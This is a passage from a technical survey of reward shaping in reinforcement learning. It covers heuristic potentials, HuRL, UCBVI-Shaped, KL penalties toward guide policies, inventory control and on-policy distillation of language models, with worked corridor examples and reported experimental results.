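| Logistics (250) | 0 | 106 | 54 | 243 | 80 |
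| Miconic, a lift task (442) | 143 | 442 | 442 | 442 | 441 |

The learners with shaping solved far more problems than those without, but part of that gap comes from the heuristic itself, which remains in the shaped learner's final estimate. An untrained network that output zero everywhere would have matched the "alone" columns. Compared with those columns, training helped in blocks, and in ferry with h_add. It made results much worse in logistics, even though the shaped learners had reached goals in training more than five times as often as the unshaped one. Training also reduced the number of problems solved with h_FF in satellite, a domain about scheduling observations, from 222 of 250 to 163. More successes on small training problems did not guarantee estimates that worked on large ones.

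### Nine reward designs compared

In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Symposium on Combinatorial Search, 2026), Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues compared a heuristic potential with eight other designs. For all but one of them, they trained the learner with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that changes a policy in small steps to favour actions with a positive estimated advantage. The problems came from nine domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The learner went through them ten times, with 30 seconds per attempt, and each result is an average of three runs. There were no separate test problems, so the comparison does not measure generalization.

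Most of the designs use a simple count of how many goal facts hold in a state.

| Design | What the learner receives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic potential | The terminal reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 41.6% |
| Terminal reward | The count in the last state, paid at the end | 40.4% |
| Difference | The change in the count at each step | 39.5% |
| Terminal reward with step cost | As above, minus a constant per step | 39.1% |
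| Difference with decay | The change in the count plus a small term that favours short plans | 38.9% |
| Difference with step cost | The change in the count minus a constant per step | 38.6% |
| Maximum so far | Only increases over the highest count reached so far | 32.6% |
| Relative difference | The change divided by the current count | 28.1% |
| Direct preference optimization | No reward; training uses pairs of better and worse runs | 23.5% |

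The heuristic potential came first, but by only 1.2 percentage points over the terminal reward, with standard deviations over three runs of 0.6 and 0.4. It did better than the terminal reward in five of the nine domains. Its largest gain was in blocks, with 70.2% against 62.9%, though both figures varied by more than five points between runs. In ferry it did worse, with 5.5% against 7.4%.

An attempt that stops short of the goal can still earn some terminal reward for the goal facts it achieved, so the terminal reward is not an especially sparse baseline. Its similarity to the difference reward is unsurprising. At γ = 1, one of the two discount factors that Shuhailo and colleagues tried, the differences add up to the final count minus the initial one, which equals the terminal reward's return minus a constant that depends only on the starting state.

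The heuristic potential often led to much longer plans, for example in the rovers domain. Potential-based shaping preserves the task reward's ranking of policies, and without discounting, the terminal reward is the same for short and long plans. The learner may therefore have gained little by shortening a plan that already worked.

The choice of algorithm may also explain why the gain was much smaller than the gap Gehring and colleagues found between shaped and unshaped learners. PPO uses advantages, which a potential leaves unchanged when the value estimates are accurate, so a potential can help only by improving those estimates early in training. Gehring and colleagues instead kept the heuristic in the final estimate and used that estimate to guide a search. Shuhailo and colleagues limit their conclusion to PPO on the domains they tested.

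### Plans written by language models

Planning heuristics need a formal description of every action. A language model can produce a rough plan from much less, and the designer can then turn the plan into a potential. In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) tried this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku and Llama 3 8B. The learner's moves could have random outcomes, but the models planned for a simplified version of the task in which every move had a fixed result.

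On three small grid tasks, the models had to list individual moves such as turning left or going forward. State-action pairs in the plan received a potential. Planning usually failed. When asked for the whole plan at once, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o produced a valid one, and only in an empty room. Bhambri and colleagues then added a verifier, a program that rejects an impossible move and prompts the model for another. With the verifier, all four models reached the goal in the empty room, three did so in a room with lava, and only GPT-3.5 fetched a key and opened a door. Models still often repeated legal but useless moves until they ran out of attempts.

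For three longer tasks, the models listed only subgoals, such as picking up a key and then opening a door. The potential of a state was the number of the plan's subgoals that the learner had achieved. Here the verifier sometimes made plans worse. Claude Haiku's plans covered all five subgoals of a household task when it wrote each plan in one go, but fewer than half when it planned step by step with the verifier. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that writing a complete plan is easier for some models than planning step by step.

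They then trained learners with and without the potentials, five runs per setting. On the grid tasks, complete plans helped most where the learner had to find a key, less in the lava room, and hardly at all in the empty room, which is easy to cross by chance. Incomplete lists of moves did not help. On the longer tasks, complete lists of subgoals sped up learning a lot, and even a plan that covered only one subgoal was better than no plan. A correct subgoal is useful wherever the learner is, while a list of moves only helps a learner that is already on the planned path.

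Bhambri and colleagues use the subgoal potential to define the added reward as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without a discount factor. The invariance theorem therefore applies only when γ = 1, and otherwise the learner gains a little by lingering in states where it has achieved many subgoals. The designer must also program the verifier with the possible moves, and a designer who can do that for a small grid could often run an ordinary planner instead. Bhambri and colleagues reply that planners work only in a narrow set of domains. The planning failures come from 2024 models, but the difference between subgoals and single moves does not depend on which model writes the plan.

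Other researchers put a language model's advice directly into the learner's action values. *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics* (2024) justifies this by arguing that potential-based shaping cannot guide actions. That is true of potentials over states, but potentials over state-action pairs can guide actions. *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (2024) tests a similar approach in 20 environments and compares it with two methods in which a language model writes the reward function.

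### Looking less far ahead

With V∗ as the potential, one step is enough to recognize the best action, but an ordinary algorithm keeps the original discount factor and still estimates long sums of rewards. Cheng and colleagues therefore designed Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning (HuRL) to lower the discount factor as well.

HuRL starts from a heuristic h(s), a guess at V∗(s), and a number λ between 0 and 1. The learner collects experience in the original task but trains on a modified one, with the reward

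r + (1 − λ)γ E[h(s′)]

and the discount factor λγ. In practice the program uses h at the next state that actually occurred. For Q-learning, the new estimate of a move's value becomes

r + γ [ (1 − λ) h(s′) + λ max Q(s′, a′) ].

In HuRL, the value of the next state is a weighted average of the heuristic and the learner's own estimate. With λ = 1, the heuristic has no effect and the learner trains on the original task. With λ = 0, the learner takes the action with the highest immediate reward plus γh(s′). HuRL starts with a low λ and raises it towards 1 during training, so the learner relies first on the heuristic and later on its own experience.

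In cell 2 of the corridor at λ = 0, if h equals the true values, moving right is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and moving left is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The learner needs to look only one step ahead to choose right. If h is wrong only for cell 1, with a value of 1.2 instead of 0.81, moving left from cell 2 is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the learner moves left. From cell 1 it moves right again, because cell 2 has a higher value than cell 0. It goes back and forth between the two cells and never reaches the exit.

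Raising λ reduces the influence of the error. Moving left from cell 2 is worth 1.08(1 − λ) + 0.729λ if the learner then walks straight to the exit, while moving right is worth 0.9 for any λ. Moving right becomes the better choice once λ exceeds about 0.51. The discount factor is then 0.46, which corresponds to a horizon of about two steps, compared with ten in the original task. The learner can therefore use a much shorter horizon despite the error, but a horizon of one step is too short.

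Cheng and colleagues proved that this trade-off holds in general. The gap between the best return and the return of any policy is exactly the sum of two terms, which they call regret and bias. Regret measures how far the policy is from the best one for the modified task, and is usually easier to reduce when λ is small, because the horizon is shorter. Bias comes from training on the modified task at all. It vanishes when λ = 1 or when h = V∗. If h is within ε of V∗ everywhere, the bias is at most

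ε (1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)².

With λ = 0, this bound allows a loss of up to 100 times the error in the heuristic at γ = 0.9, and up to 10,000 times at γ = 0.99. The actual loss is often much smaller than these worst-case limits.

In tasks that never end, adding the same constant to h in every state changes neither term, so only the differences between states matter. The corridor task ends at the exit, which has a value of zero because nothing follows it. If we add 2 to h in every cell except the exit, then at λ = 0 moving left from cell 3 is worth 0.9 × 2.9 = 2.61, while finishing is worth 1.

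### Which errors do the most harm

Two heuristics can be equally far from V∗ and have very different effects. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic improvable if, in every state,

max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] ] ≥ h(s).

In words, some action has an immediate reward plus discounted heuristic value of the next state at least as high as the heuristic value of the current state. The faulty heuristic in the corridor fails this test in cell 1, where its value is 1.2 but the best move, to cell 2, is worth only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

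The distance heuristic fails in the same way in front of the wall. The learner's starting cell has a value of 0.9. Pushing against the wall is worth 0.81, and stepping away is worth 0.729, so at λ = 0 the learner pushes against the wall forever. It chooses the detour only when λ is above about 0.75, which corresponds to looking three steps ahead.

The value function of any policy is improvable, because in every state some action is at least as good as the policy's average choice. For example, the coin-toss policy's values in the corridor are much too low, but they rise towards the exit, so a learner that uses them as h at λ = 0 walks straight there.

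With an improvable heuristic, the best value in the modified task is never below h, and the bias depends only on how much h underestimates the value of the states that the best policy visits. This favours pessimistic heuristics, whereas planners traditionally want optimistic ones. An "admissible" heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, and so never underestimates the value. For example, distance measured through walls is admissible, but it is too optimistic in front of a wall.

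A heuristic can be improvable without being good. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of ten states, where a small reward lies close to the start on the left and the best policy goes right, through a penalty. They took one heuristic from the values of a short-sighted policy that goes for the small reward, and another from the values of a policy that moves at random. Both heuristics are improvable, and the short-sighted policy earns more from the starting state. Yet at λ = 0.5, only the random policy's values led to the best policy. Those values follow the same trend as V∗ across the chain. The short-sighted policy turns back before the penalty, so its values on the near side do not reflect the rewards beyond it.

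### HuRL in experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs per setting. The underlying algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns a policy and action values together. On the arm task, SAC learned poorly both with the task reward alone and with the distance heuristic added as a potential. HuRL with the same heuristic reached the best performance much faster.

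The other four tasks involved walking, running or swimming and had frequent task rewards. The heuristic was a neural network trained to predict returns, using about 500,000 recorded moves by 50 policies saved during earlier training. HuRL learned faster than SAC on all four tasks, even though SAC was also first trained to imitate the recorded moves. But the gain was small for a running robot, and HuRL may have ended with a worse policy than SAC on the swimming task. The comparison does not count the training that produced the 50 policies. Potential-based shaping with the same heuristics did worse than no shaping.

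Cheng and colleagues attribute this last result partly to scale. Soft actor-critic is sensitive to the size of the rewards, and HuRL keeps all values within the original task's range if the heuristic lies in that range. The distance heuristic falls outside it. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.9, no state can be worth less than −10, but at a distance of 0.2 from the target the heuristic is −21. Used as a potential, it adds 2.1 to the reward for each step the arm stays still there. HuRL succeeded with the same badly scaled heuristic, so the shorter horizon is the more likely explanation for the arm task.

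A test on a hopping robot also supports this. Performance was best when λ was kept at about 0.95, and it fell when Cheng and colleagues raised λ above 0.98. But this also means HuRL did not always work as designed. They had tuned the schedule for λ separately on each task, and in three of the five tasks the best schedule kept λ close to its starting value, which was 0.5 for the arm and 0.95 and 0.99 for the other two. Those learners never trained on the original task, so the guarantee that the bias disappears as λ reaches 1 did not apply to them.

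In further tests on 16 video games with image input, using PPO and the same settings for every game, HuRL improved learning on half of the games and made little difference on most of the rest. The authors warn that a bad heuristic can slow learning and suggest adjusting λ to the heuristic's quality. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) addresses this problem by constraining training.

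### How much experience a heuristic can save

HuRL saves experience by shortening the horizon. A heuristic can also save experience by letting the learner skip parts of the environment. A learner that starts in the middle of a maze, with the goal on the left, has to explore both halves if it has no prior knowledge. A good heuristic could rule out the right half early. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) proved a result of this kind in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*.

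They started from UCBVI, an algorithm that counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state and builds a model of the environment from these counts. It then plans with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tries. It keeps the value estimates optimistic, so the learner abandons an action only after enough evidence that it is worse than another.

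The modified version, UCBVI-Shaped, scales the exploration bonus by a heuristic Ṽ, so the learner spends less effort on states with low estimated values. It also caps the value estimate of every state at βṼ(s), where β is at least 1. The heuristic affects the reward used for planning only through the exploration bonus, which shrinks as the learner gains experience. UCBVI-Shaped does not add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task reward. The theorem is therefore about the usefulness of a heuristic for exploration, and does not prove that ordinary reward shaping speeds up learning.

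The main assumption is that V∗(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state, so the cap is never below the true value. The theorem also requires finite sets of states and actions, episodes of a fixed length H, rewards between 0 and 1 that the learner knows in advance, and states that each occur at only one time step. The designer can meet the last condition by including the time step in the state.

The cap lets the learner rule out actions. If the reward for an action plus the cap on the next state is below V∗ in the current state, the action cannot be the best one. The smaller the gap Δ between these two numbers, the longer it takes to detect. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner tries such an action at most on the order of (βṼ_max / Δ)² times before giving up on it, where Ṽ_max is the highest value of the heuristic. The learner then also stops visiting states it could reach only through such actions.

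The theorem limits the total regret, which is the return that the learner loses over T episodes compared with always following the best policy. Leaving out logarithms again, the main term is

H β Ṽ_max √(S_r A T),

where A is the number of actions and S_r is the number of states that remain after the learner has ruled out the others. The rest of the expression grows only logarithmically with T. The bound for the ordinary algorithm has all the states in place of S_r and H² in place of HβṼ_max.

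Ruling out half the states reduces the main term by a factor of only 1.4, because the number of states appears under a square root. The other saving can be larger. If episodes last 100 steps but no episode can earn more than 1 in total, a heuristic that never exceeds V∗, with β = 1.5, replaces one factor of 100 with a factor of at most 1.5. But both figures compare upper bounds, and the actual learning times may differ by more or less.

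The two methods respond differently to errors in the corridor. Suppose the cap on cell 1 is again wrongly set to 1.2. Moving left from cell 2 then has a ceiling of 1.08, which is above the true value of 0.9, so the learner cannot rule it out immediately. It tries the move and eventually learns that it is worse. At λ = 0, HuRL would never have corrected the mistake. But if the cap on cell 3 is too low, at 0.7, moving right from cell 2 can never appear to be worth more than 0.63. The learner would still end up moving right in the corridor, because there is no other way out. But if a three-move detour around cell 3 also led from cell 2 to the exit, it would be worth 0.81, and the learner would keep preferring it however much experience it gathered. So UCBVI-Shaped needs a heuristic that is high enough after scaling by β, whereas HuRL can work with values that are too low as long as they rise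 in the right direction.

Gupta and colleagues ran simulations in three mazes: an open grid, a single corridor, and a double corridor with the start in the middle and the goal on one side. They built the heuristic by multiplying each state's true value by a random factor within a range set by β. UCBVI-Shaped had the lowest regret in all three mazes. A version with only the cap usually came second, ahead of one with only the scaled bonus. The advantage was much larger in the double corridor, where the heuristic could rule out one side, than in the single corridor, where all exploration leads in the same direction.

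Larger errors did little harm on the open grid until they became extreme, but they slowed learning considerably in the corridors, where few paths lead to the goal. The designer does not have to know β in advance, because a second algorithm can choose among several values during training. This worked about as well as knowing β when the errors were moderate. However, all of these heuristics came from the true values, so their errors were random and limited in size. The simulations did not include errors that affect a whole region at once, such as those in a distance estimate that ignores a wall.

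## Rewards for staying close to a guiding policy

A heuristic has to put a number on every state, while a guiding policy only has to act. Many designers already have such a policy: a shop's ordering rule, a controller that an engineer wrote for a robot, or an earlier learner that stopped halfway through training. The simplest way to turn it into a reward is to charge the learner for disagreeing with it. In every state s that the learner visits, the training program also runs the guiding policy on s, measures how far the learner's choice lies from the guide's, and trains the learner on

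r′ = r − β D(s, a).

Here D is the distance and β, a number above zero, sets the price of disagreement. The added reward F is −βD.

Suppose the guide in the corridor moves right everywhere except in cell 2, where it moves left. On its own, it would shuttle between cells 1 and 2 forever. Let D be 1 when the learner's move differs from the guide's and 0 otherwise. In cells 0, 1 and 3, the learner now gets useful feedback on every move, long before its first success. In cell 2, moving right incurs a penalty of β and leads to a discounted reward of 0.9, so it is worth 0.9 − β, while following the guide forever earns nothing. With β = 0.5, the best policy moves right in cell 2 and reaches the exit. With β = 1, the best policy is to shuttle as the guide does. A penalty like this is not a difference of potentials, so the invariance theorem does not apply and the guide's mistakes can change the best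 policy.

### Measuring the distance

When actions are quantities, such as an order size or a motor force, the program can subtract the guide's action from the agent's and use the absolute difference or its square as the penalty. Compared with the absolute difference, the square penalizes small deviations less and large ones more. Both assume that numerically similar actions have similar effects, which can be wrong. For example, if the guide steers a car to the left of a tree, driving straight into the tree is closer to the guide's action than passing safely on the right.

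Moves in a game and words in a sentence have no natural distance between them, so designers compare probabilities instead. One option is to add β log π_g(a|s) to the reward, where π_g(a|s) is the probability that the guide gives to the learner's action. The logarithm is zero for an action that the guide was certain to take and becomes more negative as the action becomes less likely. If the guide picks A 70% of the time and B 30%, the logarithm is −0.36 for A and −1.20 for B. A learner that maximizes this reward alone always picks A instead of reproducing the guide's mixture.

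KL divergence compares the whole mixture:

KL(π‖π_g) = Σ π(a|s) [log π(a|s) − log π_g(a|s)],

with the sum over all actions. It is zero only if the learner also picks A 70% of the time, and it is 0.36 for a learner that always picks A. The program does not have to compute the sum. It can charge the learner the term in brackets for the action it actually took, which equals the KL divergence on average. Because this term contains the learner's own probabilities, the reward for the same action changes as the learner changes.

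The KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. The "reverse" KL, KL(π‖π_g), is large when the learner often takes actions that the guide rarely takes. The "forward" KL, KL(π_g‖π), is large when the learner rarely takes actions that the guide often takes.

All these measures need the guide's actions. *Policy Optimization with Smooth Guidance Learned from State-Only Demonstrations* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings that contain only states, so there are no recommended actions to compare with the learner's.

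### The best policy under a KL penalty

For reverse KL, one can write down exactly how far the learner will depart from the guide. Take a single state, and let Q(a) be the value of action a there, including all later rewards and penalties. The learner chooses its probabilities π(a) to maximize

Σ π(a) Q(a) − β Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π_g(a)].

Now define a candidate policy

π∗(a) = π_g(a) exp(Q(a)/β) / Z,

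where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = β log π∗(a) − β log π_g(a) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms with π_g cancel, and what remains is

β log Z − β KL(π‖π∗).

The learner cannot change the first term, and the second reaches its best value, zero, when π = π∗. The best policy therefore weights each of the guide's probabilities by exp(Q(a)/β). *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this a reward-tilted version of the teacher.

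Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0.5, the episode then ends, and the guide picks the better action only 10% of the time. At β = 1, the weights are 0.1 × e¹ = 0.27 and 0.9 × e^0.5 = 1.48, so the learner picks the better action about 15% of the time. At β = 0.1, they are 0.1 × e¹⁰ = 2,203 and 0.9 × e⁵ = 134, which gives about 94%. The guide's average reward is 0.55, and the learner's is 0.58 at β = 1 and 0.97 at β = 0.1. Always choosing the better action would give a reward of 1, but for any β above zero, a mixture scores higher once the penalty is subtracted.

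If the guide never picks the better action, that action's weight is 0 × exp(Q/β), which is zero however large Q is and however small β is. The result is different with forward KL. The table shows how often the learner picks the better action at the optimum under both kinds of KL.

| Guide's share of the better action | β | Learner's share with KL(π‖π_g) | Learner's share with KL(π_g‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
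| 10% | 1 | 15% | 17% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 94% | 82% |
| 0% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 0.1 | 0% | 80% |

Forward KL lets the learner take actions that the guide avoids, but the learner can't drop any action that the guide uses, because the penalty would then be infinite.

Neural network guides rarely give any action a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability has nearly the same effect. If the guide picks the better action once in a million times, β has to fall below about 0.036 before the learner picks it half the time.

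In a task with many steps, the same β restrains the learner more in some states than in others. In the corridor, with β = 0.1 and a guide that picks each move by coin toss, the best policy moves right 95% of the time in cell 3, 93% in cell 2, 89% in cell 1 and only 71% in cell 0. The penalty has more influence far from the exit because the two moves have similar values there. A good guide therefore helps most in those states, but they are also where the learner has the most difficulty overruling a bad one.

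### Guides that work only in some states

Engineers often have a controller that works near certain operating conditions and nowhere else. Daoudi, Robu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides*, looked for the best way to use one. They assume that the designer can supply a function λ(s), between 0 and 1, for how far to trust the guide in each state. Their "reward guided" learner trains on

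r + β λ(s) M(s),

where M measures closeness to the guide's action a_g. It is either the negative squared distance, −‖a − a_g‖², or log π(a_g|s), the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the guide's action. The designer chooses by hand how β changes during training.

Daoudi and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. The first uses the guide's action wherever λ is high enough. The second leaves the reward unchanged and adds βλM to the objective that the program maximizes when it updates the policy. The third, their own method, adds a learned correction of limited size to the guide's action. All the learners used soft actor-critic, with five runs per setting.

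The reward-guided learner did poorly on all three test tasks. In Ball in Cup, the learner swings a ball on a string into a cup, with help from a half-trained policy while the ball hangs below the cup. In Point-Mass, it steers a point to a small target, with a guide that was trained on a larger target. In Safe Cartpole Swingup, it swings up a pole on a cart and incurs a penalty of 1,000 if the cart leaves its range. The guide for this task just pushes the cart back towards the centre at full force.

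Daoudi and colleagues show the reward-guided results only as learning curves. For the other methods, they give the area under the learning curve, where a method would score 1 if it performed at the best observed level from the start.

| Task | No guide | Guide in control | Closeness in the policy update | Guide plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Point-Mass | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
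| Safe Cartpole Swingup | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Average of all six tasks | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

Critics object that a reward for staying close to a guiding policy can change the goal of the task, and that its influence is hard to control once it is part of the reward. They also think the method is poor at giving the learner a good start and keeping it safe. A penalty steers the learner only after it has been experienced, which is too late if the first mistake breaks the robot. However, they note that a reward-guided learner can eventually do better than a bad guide, whereas a learner that hands over control cannot.

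Another possible reason for the poor results, at least when M is log π(a_g|s), is that M depends on the learner's policy in the state but not on the action it takes. If the guide recommends A and the learner currently picks A half the time, the added reward is β log 0.5 whether the learner takes A or B. The added reward therefore doesn't favor A over B. It only makes states where the learner already agrees with the guide look better than others. Adding the same term to the policy update works, because the update can raise the probability of A directly.

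With continuous actions, π(a_g|s) is also a probability density, which can exceed 1. For a Gaussian policy centred on the guide's action with a standard deviation of 0.1, log π(a_g|s) is about 1.4 per action dimension. At β = 1, a learner could then earn more per step from agreeing with the guide while the ball hangs below the cup than the reward of 1 per step for having the ball in the cup.

So the experiment is evidence against this formula more than against closeness rewards in general, but later researchers have also moved the closeness term out of the reward. In *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025), a vision-language model recommends actions, and until a fixed training step, the learner's policy update includes a term for imitating them.

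### Paying the penalty back

A designer can use the distance as a potential, which keeps it in the reward without causing a lasting bias. *Reward shaping to improve the performance of deep reinforcement learning* (De Moor, Gijsbrechts and Boute, 2022) does this for a shop that sells perishable goods. In each period the learner orders between 0 and 10 units. It pays for units it orders, stores or throws away, and for demand it cannot meet. The best order depends on the age of everything in stock and on the way, so exact solutions quickly become impossible to compute as shelf life increases.

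Inventory researchers have good rules of thumb for this problem, and De Moor and colleagues used two of them as teacher policies. The base-stock policy orders enough to bring the total stock up to a fixed level. A refinement called BSP-low-EW, the best rule known at the time, switches between two levels depending on how much stock there is, and adds the number of units that will probably expire before the order arrives.

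If a†(s) is the teacher's order in state s, the potential of ordering a units is

Φ(s, a) = −k |a†(s) − a|,

with k = 50. The added reward is

F = Φ(s_t, a_t) − γ⁻¹ Φ(s_(t−1), a_(t−1)),

a "look-back" form that Wiewiora and two colleagues proposed in 2003 together with the form that uses the next action.

Suppose the teacher would order 5 units and the learner orders 3. The learner immediately loses 100, whereas ordering the average demand of 4 units costs 12. In the next period, the second term returns 100/0.99, or about 101, which is worth exactly 100 after discounting. The learner thus gets an immediate and very strong signal for each decision, but every penalty is returned one period later, so the added rewards cancel over a long run.

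With the look-back form, unlike the one that uses the next action, the learner does not have to add the potential back when it compares actions. The added return still to come at time t is −γ⁻¹Φ(s_(t−1), a_(t−1)), which depends on the previous action and not on the one the learner is about to choose.

However, the learner's network receives only the current state, not the previous action or the teacher's assessment of it. The network can therefore learn only the average refund over all the ways the learner reaches that state. For a fixed policy, this average is a constant for each state and does no harm, but during training the average changes as the policy changes. De Moor and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot prove that the best policy stays the same. Some learners outperformed their teacher, which they take as a hint of invariance. This is weak evidence, because a learner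 with an ordinary penalty can also outperform its guide, as in the corridor with β = 0.5.

They first tested goods that last two periods, in eight settings that differed in delivery time, the cost of waste, and whether customers take the oldest or newest items. For each method and setting, they trained 50 deep Q-networks for 2,000 episodes of 1,000 periods and kept the best one. With base-stock as the teacher, the shaped network beat its teacher but did no better than an unshaped network, which also usually beat base-stock. With BSP-low-EW as the teacher, the shaped network clearly beat the unshaped one, and it also beat the teacher in four of the eight settings.

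Comparing only the best of 50 networks understates the benefit of shaping. Averaged over all 50, shaped learners had lower costs than unshaped ones and varied less, even with the weaker teacher. This average matters more to a firm that can afford to train only a few networks. The best base-stock learner and the best unshaped network ended up about equal, but the base-stock learner reached its final level in fewer episodes.

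For goods that last three to five periods, the unshaped network often did worse than base-stock, and shaping with either teacher improved the network's results. At these longer shelf lives, the learners rarely beat BSP-low-EW, perhaps because that rule is already close to the best policy. The training settings may also have contributed, since De Moor and colleagues tuned them only for the shortest shelf life.

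They also tried learning the potential with a second network, the approach whose guarantee Behboudian and colleagues had refuted. Learners trained this way generally ended up like those without shaping.

### Building the rule into the policy

Another way to use an ordering rule needs no added reward. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe the system that orders stock for Tmall, an online marketplace run by the Chinese company Alibaba. Their network does not output an order. It outputs a target level, and the program orders

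max(target − total stock, 0),

where total stock includes deliveries on the way. If the target is 12 and there are 9 units in stock or on the way, the program orders 3.

Before training, a network's output usually varies little from state to state. If that output is the order, the shop orders about the same amount however much stock it has. De Moor and colleagues found that their unshaped networks often got stuck near such a constant order. If the output is instead a target stock level, the untrained network is already close to a base-stock policy. A second technique multiplies the network's outputs by recent and forecast demand, so that popular products get larger orders. Xie and colleagues call both techniques "policy regularization".

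The network can learn a target that rises and falls with the stock, which would undo the built-in rule. The technique therefore changes the policy that learning starts from and which policies are easy to reach, but it hardly restricts which policies the network can eventually learn. The reward is still the task reward, so the best policy stays the same too, and the designer does not have to choose β.

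Xie and colleagues report that their technique improved all three training methods they tried, most of all when they had little time for tuning. By October 2025 the system managed all products on Tmall, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. They present the technique as an alternative to penalties, and cite De Moor and colleagues as an example of modifying the reward. But the designer must be able to write the rule as a formula with a gap for the network to fill, while a distance penalty works with any guide that the program can run, including another neural network.

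### The KL penalty in language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Here, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. Developers who train such a model with reinforcement learning often subtract β times the reverse KL between the model and a reference model from the reward. In training from human feedback, the reference is usually the model as it was before this stage, as *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* points out, but it can also be a separate, stronger teacher. The formula for the best policy is the same in both cases. That policy never writes a response that the reference model would never write, and a response that the reference model rarely writes needs a large reward to become common.

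In on-policy distillation, developers often leave out the task reward altogether. The model in training, called the student, writes a response, and for each token it receives

log π_T(token) − log π(token),

where π_T is the teacher's probability and π the student's own. Without a task reward, the best policy is simply the teacher's. Some developers use several teachers for different subjects. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which a routing function picks the teacher that fits each question.

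Computing the exact KL takes a lot of processing because it compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), most developers use only the token that the student wrote, and some use the student's k most likely tokens. With a single token, the program treats the reward above as a fixed number during the update, although it depends on the student's own probability. The update is still correct on average because the term this leaves out is the average change in log π over the student's choices, which is always zero since the probabilities add up to 1.

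### When teacher and student differ widely

The reward for a single token is lopsided. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5, the reward is at most log(1/0.5), or 0.69, which happens when the teacher is certain of that token. If the teacher gives it a probability of one in a million, the reward is −13.1. The penalty also doesn't show which other token would have been better, in a vocabulary that may have about 150,000 tokens.

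Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, argue that this is why reverse KL fails when teacher and student are far apart. They trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with two different teachers. Training went smoothly with a larger model from the same family. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model from a newer family, the student's scores fell, its updates became erratic and its responses kept getting longer within about 100 training steps. Using the student's 100 most likely tokens instead of a single sampled token did not help, so sampling noise was probably not the cause.

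Their alternative, TGPO, uses forward KL. The student still writes the response, but at each position training raises the student's probability of writing the teacher's most likely next token. Liu and colleagues did not put this guidance into the reward because a reward changes the probability of the token the student wrote, while the guidance concerns the teacher's token. The log π(a_g|s) reward of Daoudi and colleagues has the same mismatch. TGPO therefore adds the guidance to the objective for the policy update, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

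The table gives average scores for a larger student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the reasoning model as the teacher. GRPO++ is a training method that compares several responses to the same question and favours those that score above average.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Teacher's token rewards only (OP Distill) | 25.7 | 18.4 |
| Task reward and reverse KL (KDRL) | 41.7 | 53.6 |
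| Task reward only (GRPO++) | 43.4 | 52.1 |
| TGPO with constant weight | 44.1 | 56.0 |
| TGPO with decreasing weight | 45.6 | 56.8 |

In mathematics, the student did slightly worse with the reverse KL penalty than with the task reward alone. TGPO did better than both, though with a constant weight it beat the task reward alone by only 0.7 points. LUFFY, which mixes the teacher's responses into the training data, came close to TGPO, with scores of 44.4 and 56.4. Using more of the teacher's distribution than its most likely token made no consistent difference.

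The distance between teacher and student is a less certain explanation for the failures. The two teachers in the first experiment also differed in size and in how they reason. Combining the task reward with reverse KL failed to converge even with the teacher from the student's own family, although each worked alone. TGPO learned fastest in that setting as well.

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, found a different problem when they treated the teacher's log-probability as a reward and checked which responses it favoured before any training. In a successful pairing, where the teacher was the student model after reinforcement learning, correct and concise responses received higher rewards. Training raised the student's accuracy on three years of AIME, a mathematics competition, from 20.9% to 37.1%. In the other pairing, Qwen3-4B taught the smaller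 Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and long, repetitive responses received the highest rewards. After training, 99.4% of the student's responses reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, though accuracy still rose from 0.2% to 5.4%.

Only 2.1% of the teacher's own responses reached the length limit, and none were severely repetitive. Training probably encouraged repetition because repeated text is easy to predict. Once a passage has appeared several times, both models give the next repeated token a probability close to 1, so the reward is close to zero, while ordinary text receives penalties. A guide that acts well can therefore still give poor rewards in states it would never have reached. When Cui and colleagues kept the same teacher but excluded from training the responses that reached the length limit, average accuracy rose by 3.08 percentage points.

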